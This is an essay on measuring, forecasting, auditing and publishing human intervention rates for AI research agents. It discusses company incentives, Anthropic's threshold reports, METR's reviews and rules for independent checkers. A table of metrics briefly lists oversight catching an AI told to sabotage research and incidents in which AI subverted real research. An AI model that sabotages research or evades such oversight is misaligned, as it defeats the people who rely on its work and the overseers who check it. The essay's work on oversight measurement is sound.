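1. **Fix the definitions.** Write down which events count, how to estimate human hours, which classifier to use and how much the agents may spend. Save a sample of logs for testing any later change. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals. Readers could therefore connect the two series.
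2. **Forecast a standardised rate.** Use a fixed task mix, so that a change in what people delegate cannot make the forecast come true. Anyone planning how many supervisors to hire also needs a separate forecast of the mix.
3. **State an interval.** If the rate keeps halving every seven and a half months, it will be about 0.14 in July. A reasonable 80% interval might be 0.08 to 0.24, which allows for a faster decline or almost none. The interval should reflect doubt about the trend as well as sampling error.
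4. **Name what would refute it.** A rate above 0.24 would count against continued halving. The laboratory should also decide in advance which results would undermine an apparently successful forecast. If supervisors catch fewer planted errors, or the new agent needs as much help as the old one on a fixed panel of tasks, the fall did not come from a better agent.
5. **Score it on the chosen date.** Publish the result whether or not it is flattering, and compare it with a simple rival forecast, such as no change.

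A standard score for an 80% interval is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.08 to 0.24 and another gives 0.08 to 0.40. If the July rate is 0.15, they score 0.16 and 0.32, so the first does better because the interval is narrower. If the rate is 0.30, the first scores 0.76 (0.16 + 10 × 0.06) and the second still scores 0.32. One result could be luck, but forecasts for a dozen categories of work would soon show whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow.

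Forecasts of METR's horizon show why the first step matters. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. By early March she considered this much too conservative. The latest estimate, about a working week, is close to her upper figure of 40 hours, but METR had added longer tasks by then. Nobody can tell exactly how accurate her forecast was without an estimate based on the January tasks.

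## Reporting the figures so that outsiders can trust them

A company decides what to count, which unit to use and which results to publish, and it usually has a reason to prefer one answer. With research automation, it has reasons to show more progress as well as reasons to show less.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Companies have a commercial interest in reporting that their agents work with little human help. Investors may expect faster research from such companies, and a low intervention rate would support OpenAI's claim to be on course for an automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on research tests for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies may omit weak ones. They add that a company could undermine its own advertising by showing that agents do much better with human help. A high intervention rate might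 have the same effect.

A company that reports low autonomy can avoid triggering rules, including its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that links stronger precautions to stated levels of capability, and all three frameworks cover AI research. OpenAI's 2025 version sets its "High" level at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

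The fear of government intervention has some basis. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). To enforce such a ban, officials would have to decide how much of the building people still do, and a company could cite a broad count of interventions, including every routine approval, as evidence that people still do much of it. Companies also try to shape the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law.

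In the earlier comparison of a team's March and September logs, interventions fell by 67% per agent running hour but rose by 67% per turn. A company could show investors the first figure and legislators the second, and both would be true. Committing in advance to one definition and one unit for every audience would prevent this.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's reports on automated research are a partial test of whether these incentives affect what a company publishes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million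 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between the two reports, as the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Chan and colleagues, writing in March, describe the older threshold as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. The July version, as Cotra describes it, requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that the cause plausibly be AI rather than, for example, more computing power. The fastest sustained rate in a period is at least as high as the average, so the new threshold may be harder to cross. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but readers who see only the new threshold can't tell whether the models would have crossed the old one.

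In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic showed METR, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

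In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had filed an S-1, the form companies submit before selling shares to the public, which told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

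These events are consistent with a company playing down automation, but they are weak evidence of it. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, and the company let METR read the less reassuring wording. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, a different risk, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was more open about the threshold in its S-1, possibly because it wanted to impress investors. But the law also punishes companies for misleading investors, and there had been several months of further progress by then.

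The clearer fault is that the public wording hid the uncertainty. METR's alternative analyses of the benchmark data put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, so nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below two. The company could have published a range without revealing how it trains its models. Reports of intervention rates should also give a range, especially if a rule or a promise depends on whether the rate crosses a threshold.

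### Where interventions fit among other metrics

Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* sets out fourteen metrics and recommends who should start collecting the more neglected ones. The last column gives their view of how sensitive each would be to disclose.

| | Metric | Who should start | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI scores on research tests | Companies | Low |
| 2 | Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies | Low to moderate |
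| 3 | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Not assigned | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Not assigned | Low to moderate |
| 5 | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Not assigned | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies; third parties design surveys | Low |
| 7 | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies; governments in confidence; third parties design surveys | High |
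| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Companies; third parties write the software | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of oversight | Companies | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Incidents in which AI subverted real research | Companies; governments in confidence | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies; third parties from public sources | Moderate to high |
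| 12 | How companies divide their computing power | Companies; governments in confidence; third parties from public sources | High |
| 13 | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies; governments in confidence | Moderate |
| 14 | Actions that AI may take at each level of human approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

Intervention data would belong with metrics 8 to 10, which track everyday research, and would be most useful alongside metric 9. Under metric 9, a company would record who reviewed each of a random sample of outputs, such as code changes and analyses, what defects each had, and whether someone found them during review, after review or once the work was in use. An intervention log would add the corrections people made while the agent was still working. If these early corrections fell and the number of defects found late rose, people had probably become worse at noticing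 mistakes. Metric 14 would show whether the agents' permissions had changed over the same period.

Only the company can collect this data, because it holds the logs. But an outside group could write the coding scheme and a test set for classifiers, much as Chan and colleagues want third parties to design surveys and time-tracking software. They also suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide aggregates. Aggregate intervention figures would be meaningless unless companies shared a definition. The duplicate-filter session, for example, contained three, six or ten interventions depending on the definition.

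Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. If people were holding up research at one remaining step, automating that step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. An intervention rate has the same weakness, which is a good reason to publish it by category and at least every quarter.

### A sample report with invented numbers

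A usable report lets readers recalculate the headline rate and check for the most likely ways it could be misleading. The laboratory described below and every number in both tables are invented.

| Invented laboratory | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, definition version 2 | 8,700 | 8,820 |
| Delegated work, in human-equivalent hours | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| **Interventions per hour, version 2** | **0.29** | **0.22** |
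| 95% interval, from resampling supervisors | 0.25–0.33 | 0.19–0.25 |
| Interventions per hour, version 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Version 2 rate, standardised to the April–June task mix | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Share of research hours not delegated | 45% | 38% |
| Sessions with a serious missed error, in a random 200 without interventions | 18 | 24 |
| Planted errors that supervisors caught | 81 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
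| Number of supervisors | 180 | 240 |
| Supervisors with under three months' experience of the agents | 15% | 35% |

Version 1 of the definition counted corrections, takeovers, answers to the agent's questions, and missing access or information. Version 2, which took effect on July 1, adds repairs within 30 days of delivery. The laboratory recounted the earlier quarter under the new definition and continued the old series. The next table uses version 2 and breaks down the July–September interventions by Epoch AI's six categories.

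| Invented laboratory | Interventions | Delegated hours | Interventions per hour | Hours not delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 120 | 200 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Design | 900 | 1,800 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Build | 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Run | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Analyse | 2,400 | 6,000 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Communicate | 400 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 60% |
| **All** | **8,820** | **40,000** | **0.22** | **38%** |

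The laboratory could truthfully announce that interventions per hour had fallen by 24%. With the task mix held constant, the fall is 14%, so easier work explains part of the 24%. The share of planted errors that supervisors caught also fell by 16%, from 81% to 68%. If supervisors missed real errors at the same rate as planted ones, and nearly all interventions corrected real errors, the agents made about 0.36 errors an hour in the first quarter (0.29 / 0.81) and 0.37 in the second (0.25 / 0.68). On these figures, the agents had not improved. They may have improved somewhat, because the size of the drop in planted errors caught is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 25 percentage points. The laboratory should find out whether its many new supervisors are the reason for the drop.

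The old series is also needed because, if the laboratory had only switched definitions, readers would have compared 0.24 with 0.22 and seen a fall of 8%. That would have hidden most of the fall, whereas Apple's change of definition in 2018 made its reported figures look much better. The undelegated share gives context for the overall rate by showing that people still do 95% of the deciding themselves, even if they rarely correct an agent that is writing code.

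Raw figures also let readers try explanations other than the publisher's. METR published a chart of the benchmark scores behind its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart to allow for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The later trend was then 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, compared with METR's 1.9. This was one reader's quick exercise, done with an AI model's help, but outsiders cannot do even that with the evidence Anthropic redacted.

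### Who checks the figures

Readers of the sample report still have to trust the laboratory's labels and its audit. An independent checker could draw 200 sessions at random, label them again under the written definition, plant some errors of its own and recalculate the rate. At two hours a session, the labelling would take 400 hours. METR's much broader assessment of Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours, based on the staffing reported by Bot Mutiny. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Recounting interventions is a repeatable test, because two checkers with the same logs and definition should get nearly the same answer.

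AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

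The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Yet Anthropic redacted this assessment heavily. The likely reason is that the review relied on a single internal report, while the November assessment drew on sensitive data about training, which gave Anthropic more to redact.

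Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds, according to Brinsa. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Intervention data should need less redaction, because an overall rate reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models. The hours in each category reveal more, but if a company withholds them, the checker can still confirm the standardised rate and state whether any missing figure would change the conclusion.

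Checkers should also record changes to their own reviews. When METR (2026) revised its review of the February report, it published the original and the update together, with an appendix on the differences.

An evaluator's independence is harder to guarantee than its access. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it says on its website that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that depends on this access has some reason not to offend the company providing it. A company could reduce this pressure by promising access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes.

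In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could check an intervention rate without much difficulty, but a company that chooses its own auditor and agrees on the scope of the audit could leave the rate out. The government could prevent this most simply by including automation figures in the minimum scope of an audit.

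### Should publication be compulsory?

When reporting is voluntary, companies tend to publish figures when it suits them, in whatever unit suits them. California's compulsory reports had serious flaws, but they gave the public mileage and counts that were not available in states without such a rule. The state's newer Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is less specific. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, as Chan and colleagues note. A company could presumably do this without giving any rate.

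Compulsory publication also carries risks. A competitor could learn from a detailed table which parts of its research a company had managed to automate. Giving the logs to outsiders creates another place they could be stolen from, and evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. In May they also tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having checkers work on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, avoids most of the risk of sharing logs.

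Checking the figures would also burden small companies more than large ones. Reviewing 200 sessions a quarter would take 400 hours, which is 1% of the hours of work the hypothetical laboratory delegated but 20% for a start-up that delegated 2,000 hours. A rule should therefore exempt small companies or let them review fewer sessions.

Congress could instead subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. This might reveal far more than a redacted report. But a subpoena would produce only the records the company happens to have at the time, and outsiders need the same records, kept in the same way, every quarter.

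On balance, the best rule would require large companies to log interventions under a shared definition, have the logs independently checked, and publish the totals, the standardised rate, the undelegated share and the audit of missed errors. Companies could give the hours by category to the checker immediately and publish them a year later. The law should not make restrictions or permissions depend on the rate. If a rate below 0.1 triggered restrictions, a company could make pointless corrections to stay above it. If a company needed a low rate to get permission for something, its staff would have a reason to let mistakes pass.

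### Keeping the rate out of targets

Even without a legal limit, managers might turn a published rate into a target. If the invented laboratory asked its teams to get from 0.22 interventions an hour to 0.18, the quickest way would be to skip almost one intervention in five. Uber's target for miles per intervention created a similar temptation. A laboratory should therefore keep the figure out of staff appraisals, bonuses and team goals, and publish no rates for individual teams. Anthropic already takes a similar approach to code. It publishes how much code its engineers merge, but says that it doesn't reward them for the number of lines they write.

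The engineers responsible for improving the agents need a goal, and they can use the fixed panel of tasks for this, because its supervisors are assigned at random and have no stake in the result. Rewarding people for intervening more would also be a mistake, since they would then interrupt runs that were going well.

A more serious objection is that staff will know what the company wants even without a formal target. If the chief executive announces a falling intervention rate every quarter, a researcher may hesitate before stopping an agent, and no written policy will prevent that. Executives whose shares gain value from the announcement have a stake in the figure whatever the appraisal rules are.

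A laboratory could test how much this matters by showing a random half of its teams their own intervention rate each month and giving the other half no figures. It could then plant errors and compare how many each group caught, to check whether seeing the rates had made teams less willing to step in. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share caught from 80% to 70%, the laboratory would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more if teams differ widely. A large company could manage that in a year. If the teams that saw their rates caught fewer errors, the laboratory should stop showing team rates to anyone who supervises agents. Finding no difference would be only partly reassuring, because both groups would still hear the company's public announcements.
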